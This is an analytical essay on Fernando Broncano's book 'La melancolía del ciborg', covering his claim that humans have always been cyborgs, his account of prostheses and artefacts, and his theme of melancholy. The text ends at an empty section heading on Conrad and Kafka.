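# Fernando Broncano's "La melancolía del ciborg" (2009) and the claim that humans have always been cyborgs

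## The book, its author and the idea of the cyborg

Fernando Broncano's *La melancolía del ciborg* (2009; "The Melancholy of the Cyborg") is a work of philosophy about humans and the things they make. A cyborg is ordinarily understood as a creature that is part organism and part machine, but Broncano applies the word to all humans. For him, cyborgs are beings made of organic materials and technical products, such as clay, writing and fire. On this view, humans were already cyborgs before pacemakers or computers arrived, because they evolved among artefacts. The title refers to the melancholy of beings whom this history has uprooted.

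### Broncano's career and the book of 2006

Broncano was born in 1954 in the province of Salamanca and took his doctorate at the University of Salamanca in 1981. His supervisor was Miguel Ángel Quintanilla (Pinto Freyre, *Agentes, prótesis e inter y ecodependencia*, 2019). He then studied at Brown University under Ernest Sosa, a philosopher of knowledge, and later held a chair of logic and philosophy of science at the Universidad Carlos III in Madrid. The Science Media Centre's page *Fernando Broncano* now lists him as professor emeritus. The Universidad Carlos III biography *Fernando Broncano* gives his general field as rationality and adds that he moved from there to the philosophy of mind and of technology.

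Broncano divides his work into stages in his *Curriculum Vitae* of January 2020. Until 1990 he studied scientific rationality, particularly research programmes. He then studied how individuals reason, using evidence from experimental psychology, before turning to technology in *Mundos artificiales* (2000) and to knowledge in *Saber en condiciones* (2003). The cyborg book came as his interest was shifting towards artefacts and personal identity, the subjects of *La estrategia del simbionte* (2012) and *Sujetos en la niebla* (2013). Pinto Freyre reads these two books and the 2009 book as sources of a single account of agency, artefacts and the cyborg. Chacón, an Argentine writer who discussed the 2009 and 2013 books side by side, finds in both the idea that people arrive at an identity through long work that needs scaffolding. Broncano looks for that scaffolding in artefacts in the 2009 book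 and in stories in the 2013 one. His own summary of his career skips the years between 2006 and 2012 and omits the cyborg book, but this is weak evidence of how he rates it, because the form allows only 3,500 characters for forty years of research.

Broncano had already used the idea of the cyborg three years earlier in *Entre ingenieros y ciudadanos* ("Between Engineers and Citizens", 2006), a book about who should control technology in a democracy. Its premise is that no gap separates the natural from the artificial in human beings. Humans live on a cyborg frontier where the distinction between nature and culture no longer holds. Broncano applies this premise to a problem from Plato's dialogue *Protagoras*, in which technical skill belongs to a few specialists while everyone shares in the sense of justice. He denies that experts can simply supply the means and citizens choose the ends,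 with neither group needing to understand the other. That would work if technology were a neutral instrument outside people, but he thinks means and ends cannot be separated so neatly. He imagines a cosmopolitan democracy built by and for cyborg citizens.

On the same account, technology keeps the future open to citizens as a range of possibilities within their reach. Broncano returned to that idea in the title of the 2009 book's epilogue, "Spaces of possibility". He had used the cyborg in the 2006 book as a premise for an argument about expertise, but in 2009 he made it his subject and asked what it is like to be one.

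### The word before Broncano

Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline coined "cyborg", short for "cybernetic organism", in their 1960 article "Cyborgs and Space". Durán Allimant (2020), in *Cyborgs y diseño del cuerpo*, places the article at the end of a long history in which Europeans pictured the body as a machine. Descartes had compared the body to clocks and mills, but eighteenth-century automata could perform only a fixed task and could not adjust when their surroundings changed. Cybernetics, the science of control and communication that took shape in the 1940s and 1950s, added self-regulation, in which a system measures its own state, compares it with a target and corrects the difference. In cybernetic terms, a body that holds its temperature steady is equivalent to a machine that does the same, whatever each is made of.

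Clynes and Kline argued that an astronaut who had to keep checking and adjusting things just to stay alive would become a slave to the machine. They proposed building devices into the organism's own regulating systems, so that these tasks would run automatically and unconsciously and leave the person free to explore, think and feel. The devices would adapt the body to space, whereas a capsule only carries a piece of Earth along. Philosophers still return to these origins. In *Tesis sobre el ciborg*, for example, Alarcón Medina (2025) rebuilds the concept from the cybernetics of Norbert Wiener and Ross Ashby.

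Film and television then took up the cyborg. In the 1970s series *The Six Million Dollar Man*, engineers rebuild an injured test pilot with faster legs and sharper senses. *Blade Runner*, *The Terminator* and *RoboCop* followed in the 1980s. Durán Allimant thinks *RoboCop* is the best of these at showing the blurred line between human and machine. Its hero recognises himself, through his memories, as the dead policeman Murphy, but his programming prevents him from doing certain things. His mind is one part of a tense compound, rather than a separate controller inside the metal. The 2014 remake opens up his body and shows exactly where the man ends, and Durán Allimant thinks this ruins the idea.

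In 1985 the American philosopher Donna Haraway published the essay now known as "A Cyborg Manifesto" and brought the word "cyborg" into academic theory. She offered the cyborg as an ironic political myth, faithful to feminism, socialism and materialism. By irony she meant holding together things that are incompatible but both necessary, without reconciling them in a larger whole. The cyborg suits this purpose because it has no original unity with nature to lose or recover. Haraway was criticizing a kind of feminism that appealed to women's nature, and every politics that takes a boundary, such as that between human and animal or organism and machine, as given. Her claim that we are all cyborgs, however, was about people at the end of the twentieth century.

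### Four authors on the first page

Broncano disclaims originality in his opening sentence. He writes that Haraway, María Lugones, Rosi Braidotti and Andy Clark have already told what he is about to tell, and that the Spanish baroque novel illustrated it long before them. He lists their titles in a footnote but does not specify there what he took from each, so for Lugones, Braidotti and Clark the reader has to work this out by comparing his vocabulary and claims with theirs.

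Broncano's clearest debt is to Haraway. From her he learns to reject the division of people into natural and artificial, and to see that division as serving somebody's power. Unlike her, he dates cyborgs to the origin of the human species.

Broncano cites *Pilgrimages/Peregrinajes* (2003) by Lugones, an Argentine-born feminist philosopher. In it, she argued that people on the margins of a society have to travel between "worlds", and that others see them, and they see themselves, as a different person in each one. She also wrote of the *limen*, or threshold, a place between social structures from which the oppressed can judge and resist them. Broncano clearly borrows from her when he invites his readers to move to a "world of the limen" and describes his beings as living on a journey towards a subjective world.

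Broncano cites the Spanish edition of *Nomadic Subjects*, by the Italian-Australian philosopher Braidotti, and her later collection on feminism and sexual difference. Her nomad is a person whose identity consists of passages and relations rather than a fixed essence. In Pinto Freyre's account, Broncano's excluded people likewise cross the border of the category "human" and live inside it as nomads. The blurb from the book's publisher, Herder, which Storytel reprints, also uses "frontier", "pilgrimage" and "nomadism" as metaphors for the cyborgs' space.

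Clark, a British philosopher of mind, argued in *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003) that human brains are unusually ready to build outside aids, such as pen and paper, into their ordinary working, so people are cyborgs without any surgery. This is close to Broncano's thesis about prostheses, and Chacón uses Clark's best-known term, the "extended mind", when summarizing Broncano. But Clark is writing about how thinking works, and Broncano's concern with exclusion comes from the three feminists.

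The first chapter, "Cyborgs among other frontier beings", takes its title from that concern. Frontier beings (*seres de la frontera*) are those who do not fit the ruling categories. Broncano says that they do not know what they are because other people do not let them know, and interpret them through dichotomies that carry "the seed of domination and exclusion". The frontier is an imaginary refuge and a place of resistance. According to Pinto Freyre, its inhabitants include women, colonised peoples, workers and people whom psychiatry treats as abnormal.

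The book uses "cyborg" in two senses, which Pinto Freyre calls broad and restricted. The broad sense covers all humans, since all depend on artefacts. The restricted sense covers people whose standing as agents others deny. An agent here is someone who acts for reasons and whom others recognise as the author of the act. The link between the two senses is the claim that people shut out of ordinary spaces of action need additional prostheses to enter them, and so openly display a dependence that everyone has but most can ignore. Pinto Freyre's example is paraplegia, which fits the claim easily. The claim holds for a colonised people only if a language or a legal code can be a prosthesis, and Broncano counts both as prostheses.

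### Transhumanism and posthumanism

Transhumanism and philosophical posthumanism use the cyborg for opposite ends. Transhumanists want to change the human body and mind. The philosopher Antonio Diéguez, whom Catalán interviewed in *Debemos estar abiertos a la posibilidad de mejoras humanas éticamente aceptables* in 2025, says they defend the need, even the moral obligation, to improve people directly through biotechnology, artificial intelligence and robotics. The improvements they want include longer lives, resistance to disease and better cognition. Posthumanists want to change the concept of the human. They object that humanism put "Man" at the centre of the world and ranked women, other races, animals and nature below him.

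Rueda Etxeberria (2020) distinguishes two meanings of "posthuman" in *De la libertad morfológica transhumanista a la corporalidad posthumana*. For transhumanists, the posthuman is a future being so enhanced that we can imagine its life about as well as a chimpanzee can imagine ours. For posthumanists like Braidotti, we are already posthuman because we have stopped understanding ourselves as separate from machines, animals and the planet. Transhumanists see themselves as heirs of the Enlightenment, while posthumanists contest its legacy. Both hold that human nature is not fixed, so a thesis like Broncano's can sound transhumanist or posthumanist.

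Broncano's sources and his suspicion of the category "human" put him closer to the posthumanists, though he dislikes their label. In a passage that Pinto Freyre quotes, he writes that people often used "human" to justify domination, and that the cyborgs lack an adjective for themselves, finding "human beings" a little precious and "posthuman" a term designed for the New Age. His attitude to the transhumanist programme emerged in a dispute with the philosopher Félix Duque. He was still writing about both movements in *La escala de las cosas* (2023), which has sections on the rise of transhumanism and on the humanism he finds in critical posthumanism.

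Broncano also uses "cyborg" more broadly than Diéguez, who reserves the word for an organism closely joined to digital or mechanical parts. Diéguez tells Catalán that a teenager with a phone does not qualify, nor does someone with a pacemaker or a cochlear implant. Broncano would count all three, and for him wearing shoes would be enough.

### The plan of the book

The book discusses few implants. The section on the discomfort of prostheses takes up about four pages of a text that runs from page 15 to page 278.

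| Part | Pages | Matter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cyborgs among other frontier beings | 15–48 | Prostheses, melancholy, the natural and the artificial, suspicion of cyborgs |
| 2. Material cultures and artefacts | 49–76 | What artefacts are |
| 3. Artefacts for imagining | 77–118 | Images and visual culture |
| 4. The invention of the subjunctive | 119–160 | Narrative, paradox, simulated identity |
| 5. Not being able (to come) to be | 161–204 | Agency in dark times and places |
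| 6. More faces of power | 205–234 | Power, obedience, identity |
| 7. Pathologies of imagination and power | 235–268 | Judgement, imagination, utopian thought |
| Epilogue: Spaces of possibility | 269–278 | Agency, with a postscript for melancholy cyborgs |

Chapters 3 to 7, almost three quarters of the text, concern images, imagination, agency and power. In the second chapter, Broncano prepares for these topics by treating artefacts as historical and relational entities, meaning that an object's past and its connections with people and other objects, as well as its material, make it the artefact it is. Pinto Freyre stresses that this view is broad enough to include language and the stories people tell with it. This is why a long chapter on pictures and another on fiction belong in a book about cyborgs. The "subjunctive" of the fourth chapter is the grammatical mood for what might be or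 might have been, and Broncano counts its invention among humanity's technical achievements.

Chapter 5 is about people whose circumstances stop them from becoming agents. Broncano draws on literature, and Pinto Freyre reports his two main cases. In Joseph Conrad's *Heart of Darkness*, a rationally ordered society whose members do their duty produces evil on a large scale. In Franz Kafka's *The Trial* and *The Castle*, a bureaucracy takes decisions away from people and makes them guilty through no fault of their own. The title of chapter 6, *Más caras del poder* ("more faces of power"), is a pun, because its first two words run together make *máscaras* ("masks"). Chapter 7 goes from failures of imagination to utopian thought and ends with a section on the "therapy" of the imagination.

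The epilogue ends with a postscript addressed to melancholy cyborgs. On its final page, Broncano counts among them Jorge Riechmann, a Spanish philosopher of ecology who rejects transhumanism outright.

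## Shoes, spectacles and writing: the argument that humans were always cyborgs

### The unfinished animal

Broncano took the problem of experts and citizens from Plato's *Protagoras* in 2006. The dialogue also contains the classic version of the view he attacks in 2009. In its myth, the minor god Epimetheus has the job of equipping the animals. He does it fairly, giving slow animals defences and prey the speed to escape, but he forgets the humans, who end up with nothing of their own. His brother Prometheus repairs the mistake by stealing fire and technical knowledge from the gods.

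In the twentieth century, the German philosopher Arnold Gehlen and the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset told a similar story without the gods. In Broncano's summary, other animals are well adapted, while humans are born unprotected, keep juvenile features into adulthood (neoteny) and have few specialised organs. Humans have had to make up for this by surrounding themselves with technical objects. On this view, humans were defective before technology completed them.

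Broncano says he wants to deny this tradition and "forget Plato and Ortega". But his 2013 article on artefacts starts from the importance that Ortega gave to the human environment.

### A species that technology produced

In the traditional story, the turtle has a shell for protection and the horse has hooves for running, so a human with neither looks badly equipped. Broncano replies that this confuses what an organ does now with why it exists. He cites the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, whose name the book misprints as "Jay G. Gould" in the text and "J. J. Gould" in a footnote. Gould spent much of his popular writing attacking adaptationism, the habit of explaining every trait as evolution's solution to some problem. The panda's "thumb", which gave its name to the collection Broncano cites, is an enlarged wrist bone that happens to be good enough for stripping bamboo. In Broncano's summary,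 evolution is a matter of probabilities and of single events that contingent conditions amplify, and a trait's apparent function is not always what made it spread. So no one equipped the other animals and left humans out.

This removes the contrast between finished animals and unfinished humans, but it does not yet show that humans are cyborgs. For that, Broncano needs the further claim that the techniques and artefacts among which hominid ancestors evolved "constituted them as a species". Humans do not need technology to complete them, because they are a product of it. Broncano holds that tools existed before human beings did, whereas the tradition puts human beings first.

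The book makes this claim in a few lines, but Broncano's earlier *In media res* (2008) describes the mechanism more fully, as a loop. Human ancestors altered their surroundings with artefacts, and the altered surroundings shifted selection pressures in favour of language, technical skill, morality, aesthetics and rational agency. Those abilities then produced more artefacts. An artificial environment thus became the natural one for a species that flourishes in a "greenhouse" of artefacts. Something similar happens in each childhood, when tools, symbols and helpful adults act as scaffolding for abilities that biology alone would not have supplied.

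This is somewhat awkward, because crediting selection with morality and aesthetics is the kind of explanation Gould distrusted. Gould never denied that selection shapes traits, so the two positions are compatible, but Broncano would need evidence for each ability on his list, and he gives none.

The dating evidence, at least, now supports Broncano's argument more strongly. When the book came out, the oldest accepted stone tools were about 2.6 million years old. The Scientist's *Oldest Stone Tools Discovered* reports the later discovery in Kenya of cores and flakes from 3.3 million years ago, more than half a million years before the oldest *Homo* fossils. Science News' *Hominids may have been cutting-edge tool makers 2.6 million years ago* says only that these tools, from Lomekwi 3, "may" be that old. It dates the origin of *Homo* to possibly 2.8 million years ago, based on a jaw from Ledi-Geraru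 in Ethiopia.

It is less clear whether *Homo* came before Oldowan tools, the sharp-edged flakes that toolmakers produced systematically. *Earliest known Oldowan artifacts at >2.58 Ma from Ledi-Geraru, Ethiopia* describes the Lomekwi tools as primitive and mainly for pounding, and it dates the first *Homo* about 250,000 years before the Oldowan tools of Gona, also in Ethiopia. A more recent study, described in Utrecht University's *2.75-Million-Year-Old Stone Tools May Mark a Turning Point in Human Evolution*, nearly closes that gap. It found that people or their relatives were making Oldowan tools at Namorotukunan in Kenya from about 2.75 to 2.44 million years ago. Nobody is sure who the makers were. Smithsonian Magazine reports that teeth of *Paranthropus*, a hominin outside the genus *Homo*, were found at Nyayanga, another Kenyan site with early Oldowan tools.

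Toolmaking probably came before *Homo*, and certainly before *Homo sapiens*, by more than two million years. That fits Chacón's version of the thesis, that the human species is a product of the technical culture of earlier species. But the order alone does not show that toolmaking produced humans. Chimpanzees and monkeys crack nuts with stones, and if using tools were enough, they would be cyborgs too. Broncano has to mean dependence on tools, and *Humanismo ciborg* (Broncano, 2012) does describe humans as beings who could not go on existing without their prostheses. A stone flake cannot show when that dependence began. The same article says that prostheses create new faculties "or complete what biological evolution began", which brings back the idea that humans are unfinished animals.

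Broncano lists writing with clay and fire among the things that cyborgs are made of. But writing is only about five thousand years old, far too recent to have helped produce our species. It can still reshape the people who learn it, so it belongs to the part of his argument about childhood.

### New shoes

Broncano concedes to the tradition that humans are beings made by prostheses, but he adds that every prosthesis is a nuisance. His example is a pair of new shoes. The brain forms patterns of action that match what the limbs can do, and new shoes upset those patterns. Part of the body no longer feels like oneself and becomes a "wrong" zone, so the wearer has to adjust to the invading object. The discomfort lasts until the body and its habits have absorbed the shoes. The wearer is then comfortable again and can do new things, for instance cross stony ground that would have cut a bare foot.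 Broncano has this kind of change in mind when he says that a prosthesis alters the space of possibilities, the range of actions and lives open to a person.

In *La dimensión técnica de la política*, a lecture published in 2007, Broncano describes the end of this process from his own experience. New shoes bother the wearer, but he notices his spectacles only when he is not wearing them, and only then do they seem to him an instrument. The same is true of the hearing aids that make up for his poor hearing at high frequencies. He calls such things "transparent technology", a term he borrows from the design theorist Donald Norman.

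Absorption can also be irreversible. In a footnote, Broncano recalls Rudyard Kipling's novel *Kim*, whose hero, a street boy from Lahore (Broncano writes Calcutta), becomes a British agent. Kim goes to school, begs on the great roads and works for a horse dealer and a lama. This training and the objects that come with it change his body and perception until he can no longer return to his old life.

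The shoes are a good model for prostheses that people acquire late, but a poor one for those that matter most to the thesis. New shoes pinch because the foot is used to something else. A child learning its first language has no earlier language for it to disturb, and people who have worn clothes since birth do not experience them as an invasion. If humans have always lived among artefacts, nobody remembers acquiring the most important ones, and the claim that "every prosthesis is a nuisance" is false of them.

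### Kinds of prosthesis

Broncano's list of prostheses runs from pacemakers to religions. He calls a prosthesis restorative if it replaces a damaged function and amplifying if it creates a new one. He also distinguishes material prostheses, which are physical things, from cultural ones, which are systems of signs and symbols that change how people think. Both material and cultural prostheses can be restorative or amplifying.

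| | Material | Cultural |
|---|---|---|
| Restorative | Spectacles, hearing aids, pacemakers, artificial kneecaps | No example in Broncano; Braille would fit |
| Amplifying | Clothing, shoes, houses, cooking | Language, writing, mathematics, music |

Vaccination fits neither column, so he adds a category for it in a footnote, organic prostheses. He is most interested in the cultural amplifying kind, which he credits with the most radical changes in the history of *Homo sapiens*. Languages were the first of these. In the 2008 article, he argues that writing began as a way to represent speech but eventually changed the capacities of the brain, and that it made states, science and literature possible. Literate people could follow longer chains of inference and keep archives that no oral culture could.

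The restorative category is open to question because spectacles restore something only if there is a standard for what an eye should do, and Broncano has just told his readers to be suspicious of proper biological functions. He also moves away from such a standard when he suggests that society may come to accept the people it now calls disabled as beings who function differently. If it did, a wheelchair would be an amplifying prosthesis, like a bicycle, and very few prostheses would still count as restorative.

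### Prosthesis or tool?

In another footnote Broncano distinguishes a prosthesis, which is strictly incorporated and "becomes body", from a tool, which is an object of occasional use. This is hard to reconcile with the previous page, where his list of prostheses includes "the entire universe of tools and instruments". The list also includes houses, laws and domestic animals, each of which is also hard to reconcile with the footnote.

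People use their houses regularly, but a house does not become part of the body. It passes the test only if becoming part of a person's habits also counts. It probably should count, because Broncano says shoes become part of the body "and of its system of habits", and most people know their own home well enough to walk through it in the dark.

Some laws meet the same criterion. Drivers keep to one side of the road without looking anything up. But people consult most of a legal code only when they need it, so by Broncano's definition it is a tool. In the 2007 lecture he argues that elaborate law needs writing, because an oral culture can hand down rules only as proverbs, which barely distinguish one situation from another. Such law therefore depends on storage outside the body, which is close to the opposite of incorporation.

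Domestic animals fit the argument least well, because a cow has habits of its own and its owner does not stop noticing it. Broncano does not use the best argument for including them, which is that several populations that kept dairy herds evolved the ability to digest milk in adulthood. Herding did change human bodies, though over thousands of years.

Most items on the list count as incorporated only if incorporation means becoming part of someone's habits, rather than joining one person's body. By that definition a carpenter's hammer is incorporated too, so the same hammer is a prosthesis for the carpenter and a tool for the neighbour who borrows it once a year. The difference depends on how each person lives with the hammer, so inspecting the hammer won't reveal it. Broncano should be able to accept this, because he denies in his second chapter that an artefact is anything on its own.

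### A diesel engine on Mars

He had set out that argument in the article of November 2008, whose title and last two section headings return in chapter 2 almost unchanged. His opponents are philosophers of technology such as Kroes and Meijers, who hold that artefacts have a dual nature: a physical structure, and a function that depends on human intentions. Two other Dutch researchers, Vermaas and Houkes, turned this into a definition. A person ascribes a function to an object, relative to a plan for using it, when three conditions hold:

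- The person believes that the object has the relevant capacity and that this capacity will help the plan succeed.
- The person can justify these beliefs with a theory.
- The designers of the plan chose the object for that capacity and passed the plan on to others.

Broncano thinks this definition treats a designer's choice as if it were natural selection, because it fixes an artefact's function once and leaves out its surroundings. He argues that nothing can be an artefact without people and other artefacts. An artefact gets its meaning where the contexts of design, use and structure meet.

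His example of design is a water pump. Designing "a pump" is hardly a problem until someone specifies the circumstances. If an African grandmother has to be able to raise fifty litres an hour from fifty metres down, with a machine built from materials found near the village, the range of solutions shrinks and the engineer must know far more. For use, he points out that an aircraft has no single kind of user, since pilots, passengers, mechanics and museum visitors all do different things with it. For structure, he asks whether a diesel engine on Mars is still a diesel engine, since it would have the same parts but could not run there.

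From this Broncano concludes that artefacts "do not have a nature, but a history". Each design, for instance, leaves problems that the next designer has to solve. In a 2012 article he makes the stronger claim that artefacts "not only have history: they are histories". He also says there that humans, like artefacts, have a history but no nature, which makes his theory of pumps and engines relevant to a book about cyborgs.

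It is hard to accept Broncano's conclusion that a cast-iron pump may become a "non-artefact" within days if heat, damp and a lack of spare parts stop it working. Most people would call it a broken pump, or a bad choice of pump, and both descriptions assume that it is still a pump. Broncano does want to keep such judgements, and he bases them on control. An agent has control through an artefact if a planned result would follow, with few unplanned effects, provided the agent wanted it and the artefact worked. This gives him a reason to call the pump useless in that village, but not to say that it has stopped being a pump.

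The article also criticises the "prosthetic" conception of technology, the idea that artefacts extend human functions as a hand tool does. Broncano follows the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon in tracing this tool model to industrial society. A mobile phone that is also a clock, a toy and a recorder does not extend any one organ. In the book, a few months later, Broncano made "prosthesis" the central word of his own theory. The two texts are consistent only because he had changed the word's meaning from something that extends an existing function to something that alters what a person can do and be.

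### What the word "natural" does

Broncano is equally suspicious of the categories "natural" and "artificial". In passages from pages 27 and 28 that Durán Allimant quotes, he ties both to the past, and they do sort things by origin. The dichotomy also has political consequences, because it separates what people attribute to human beings from what they regard as external, and so sets the limit of politics and morality. Nobody has to justify what a society classes as natural. Chacón reports an example from Broncano's later thinking: people traditionally counted as natural, including women, Indians and black people, could be mistreated as mere animal bodies.

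This is a strong argument against certain uses of the distinction, but it does not show that the distinction is empty. A society that is wrong about women can still be right that a flood differs from a burst dam. Broncano's 2012 article is consistent with this. He calls artificial "all nature in which possibilities are dependent on agency", but denies that nature therefore depends on humans. The possibilities of a river, a wheat field and a marriage law presumably depend to different degrees on what agents do.

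### Tourist, migrant, transplant patient

If everyone is a cyborg, calling someone a cyborg seems uninformative. Pinto Freyre complains that Broncano does not make the term's scope clear, though he thinks a reader can distinguish its broad and restricted senses. He derives the restricted sense from the broad one. Because humans keep changing with their artefacts, they have no fixed nature, so the category "human" is always incomplete, and the people it leaves out are the first to see this. The extra prostheses they need can be cultural as well as material. Pinto Freyre gives the example of a woman who reaches the top of a company by learning the manners of the men around her, though he admits this is a generalisation.

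The derivation needs a separate premise about power, because universal dependence on artefacts does not imply that anybody is excluded. People are excluded only if some people control which artefacts count and who may have them.

Durán Allimant also argues that if "cyborg" applies equally to a tourist, a migrant and someone with a transplanted organ, it loses significance as a philosophical concept. A tourist becomes a hybrid by choice and for pleasure, while a migrant is forced into it by persecution or poverty. The patient may have waited for years on a list or bought the organ illegally. He considers it a more serious fault that Broncano doesn't trace how each of them became a hybrid, or who had power over whom. He even suspects Broncano of applying biological evolution to human history, in a form of social Darwinism updated with terms like "niche" and "genetic drift". That suspicion goes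 too far, and Durán Allimant partly withdraws it by noting that Broncano leaves the control of technology to collective design and public policy.

Broncano's text allows a fair answer to the complaint that his claim is too broad. "All humans are cyborgs" is meant to deny that anyone is purely natural, so it has to cover everyone. He can still distinguish the tourist from the migrant by their prostheses and the possibilities these open. A passport, a bank card and a widely spoken language make a border easy to cross, while a person without them is blocked. The 2008 article lists economic and physical access among the conditions of using any artefact.

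Broncano says less about the missing history and offers only fragments of it. In the 2007 lecture he says that after clocks moved to cathedral towers, guilds began to demand pay by the hour instead of by the product. In a footnote in the book, he warns that technological policies may hide eugenic ones. These illustrations don't explain how the migrant came to lack the passport. The omission is awkward because he holds that both artefacts and humans are what their histories have made them.

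## The abandoned robot child: melancholy and the reading of fiction

### From a wooden Christ to a robot

Broncano opens his first chapter with the Cristo de las Aguas, a carved Christ in a sixteenth-century Franciscan church in Ayamonte, in the province of Huelva. Its sculptor, León Ortega, was an old anarchist who had once been sentenced to death and had turned to religious carving. He shows Christ just after death, with his muscles slack and his body coming away from the cross in a movement that looks like an embrace interrupted by the nails. Broncano calls it a dark version of the Pygmalion myth, in which the artist gives life to "a dead image of a dead man".

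In Ovid's version of that myth, the sculptor Pygmalion falls in love with his own statue, which later writers named Galatea, and Venus brings it to life. Broncano finds the same impulse in Ortega, who wants a cedar trunk to live, and in the pious woman who has spent hours in front of the carving and sometimes sheds a tear for it. Both respond to something between a representation and a living body. Broncano holds that experience, in the full sense, arises only on this border, because things that fit familiar categories no longer provoke it. This is a decision about how to use the word "experience", but it explains why he turns next to a robot.

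The robot is David, the child in the film *A.I.* Stanley Kubrick had planned it for 2001, and Steven Spielberg finished it after Kubrick's death in 1999, as Barceló recounted in *A.I. (inteligencia artificial)* (2001). In Broncano's summary, David imitates a dead son as the wooden Christ imitates a god, and the mother's love makes him a son until a "true" child takes his place. This is slightly wrong about the plot, because the couple's son is not dead. He is frozen with an incurable illness, and when he recovers and comes home, he replaces the robot who was standing in for him. The mother then leaves David in a forest.

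David is not a cyborg by Broncano's definition, which requires organic material. Broncano says that the boy's body and intelligence are both artificial, yet he also credits him with a "strange hybridisation" of the organic and the crafted. The organic part can only be the mother's love, so David is a hybrid because of how she treated him rather than what he is made of.

### Galatea abandoned

Broncano supposes that if Pygmalion had stopped loving Galatea, she would have set out, like the robot boy, for the country of abandoned beings. She could not go back to being a statue, and she would no longer be the beloved whom her maker's gaze kept alive. Her abandonment would have exposed the artifice in her, but nobody could explain what she is without mentioning what Pygmalion felt for his work. Neither "natural" nor "artificial" would describe her. Broncano proposes that "we are all Galatea abandoned",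 products of an indeterminate origin and existence.

The comparison with humans fails if taken literally. Galatea and David have definite origins because someone made them, whereas humans, in Broncano's account, have no maker who could have abandoned them.

The comparison works better as a point about the recognition that every agent needs. Pinto Freyre, summarising Broncano's later thinking, calls recognition the passive side of identity and people's commitment to their own actions the active side. People control only the commitment. Recognition can stop, as the mother's love did, leaving a person with the same abilities but no agreed place. This could happen to anyone, though it happens far more often to the people Broncano calls frontier beings.

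Prostheses can also turn someone into a Galatea. Broncano writes that they "declass, declassify, transform" and make people uprooted inhabitants of new spaces. His best example is in a footnote, and he barely develops it. In Bernard Shaw's play *Pygmalion*, which Broncano dates to 1912, a professor of phonetics teaches the flower seller Eliza Doolittle to speak like a duchess to win a bet. Once he wins, he loses interest, and she asks what will become of her, because she can no longer go back to selling flowers. Eliza suits the thesis better than a robot does because she is human and her prosthesis is an accent.

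### What the cyborgs have lost

The publisher's blurb on Storytel explains the book's title with the claims that humans were born as a cyborg species and that cyborgs feel nostalgia for a natural world they cannot return to. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if humans were cyborgs from the start, no human ever lived in that world. Haraway's cyborg doesn't have this problem, because it has no lost paradise and would not recognise the Garden of Eden.

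In *El cíborg en disputa*, Lozano (2018) compares Broncano with Haraway and thinks Broncano's word "uprooted" captures very well what it means to have no story of origin. But the two ideas differ slightly, because only something that once had roots can be uprooted. The passage Lozano quotes from page 24 is more careful than the blurb. In it, the cyborgs' uprootedness is so complex that nostalgia "is transfigured into distance". Their prosthetic existence makes them aware of their strangeness in the world, and this strangeness is the origin of their melancholy. So melancholy doesn't require a lost paradise, although the passage still begins from nostalgia, which has to be for something.

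One answer is that people do lose worlds, but those worlds were artificial too. Kim cannot return to his streets, nor David to his mother's house. Someone who misses the countryside of her childhood is missing fields, walls and breeds of cattle that farmers made. Broncano comes close to this view in his 2012 article, where he says that nobody returns to the same place and refuses to see technology and culture as armour that stifles "a pure nature". On this reading, people who long for nature have lost something real but are wrong to think it was natural.

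In the epilogue, Broncano instead describes melancholy as a state of knowledge, as opposed to disenchantment or illness, and holds that modern melancholy concerns possibilities that were never realised (p. 277). In the 2012 article, he explains how such a feeling could arise. Every path people take, he writes, leaves some nostalgia for what they did not explore, and making one possibility real always brings a sense of loss. He also recommends exhausting "the field of the possible", advice that he credits to Lucretius although it is Pindar's, but he says that nobody can follow it.

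This version avoids the objection because it does not require humans to have once had a natural world. It is also a better fit for Moses, whom the Storytel blurb presents as the most representative figure of modernity. Moses crosses the desert to escape the past but is not allowed to enter the promised land. He was born in Egypt and had never lived in the land he saw before he died, so he could not have been homesick for it. He missed a future, whereas Adam would have represented a lost nature.

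The epilogue's account is incomplete, however, because knowing about an unrealised possibility is not enough to produce melancholy. The person must also have wanted it, or still want it. Most unrealised possibilities leave people indifferent, and some, such as an accident that nearly happened, leave them relieved.

### An old condition and a modern mood

A figure from the Hebrew Bible is an odd choice to represent modernity, and it points to a difficulty about dates. Broncano regards melancholy as characteristic of modern culture, but if living with prostheses were enough to cause it, Stone Age toolmakers would have felt it too. According to the blurb on Storytel, modern people saw their era as exile and as a break with tradition, and printing and travel made melancholy universal.

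The two claims are compatible if humans have always been uprooted but became aware of it only later. Printing and travel gave people other lives to compare with their own. A villager who reads about other cities learns of more lives that she might have had but never will. This explanation fits the epilogue, which defines melancholy as knowledge. It fits page 24 less well, because there prosthetic existence by itself makes cyborgs aware of their strangeness.

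Broncano's 2012 article closes with some evidence for the distinction, a text from the Mexica room of Mexico's anthropology museum that he calls one of the oldest admonitions of the cyborgs. The text tells its hearers to cut wood, work the land and plant prickly pears and agaves, because then they will have food, drink and clothing and will stand upright. These people depend on their techniques, yet nothing in the advice is melancholy. One text proves very little, and the historical claim that printing spread the mood would need evidence about how people felt before and after printing.

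### The subjunctive

Anyone who chooses gives something up, even an animal that takes one path rather than another, so the epilogue's melancholy needs a link to artefacts if it is to be particular to cyborgs. The fourth chapter, "The invention of the subjunctive", can supply one. In Chacón's summary, speaking beings inhabit two realities, the actual and the possible, and artefacts allow them to constitute the possible one. "Eliza sells flowers" describes a fact, but with the words "If Eliza had gone on selling flowers", she can imagine a life she did not have and compare it with the one she has. A creature without any such device could still face alternatives and prefer one, but it could hardly mourn the others years later or tell anyone about them.

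On this account, artefacts cause melancholy in two ways, by opening possibilities and by giving people the means to keep the unrealised ones in mind. The argument relies on Broncano's decision to count language as an artefact. Someone who thinks language is mainly a biological endowment will not accept that anybody invented the subjunctive. The argument also cannot depend on the grammatical mood itself, because Mandarin has no subjunctive verb forms and its speakers can still talk about what might have been. Broncano's title has to stand for the broader ability to represent what is not the case.

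Fiction is the most elaborate use of that ability. In the 2012 article, Broncano says that readers understand when they do things with themselves through the words of others, which makes reading a kind of rehearsal. Pinto Freyre connects this with identity, drawing mainly on the 2013 book. People have a narrative identity if they can tell their lives as a coherent series of motivated actions. They have an imaginative identity because they can also act on reasons they have only imagined so far. A student may work tonight because she pictures herself as a doctor, and such planning draws on the same capacity as regret.

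### Conrad, Kafka and agent luck

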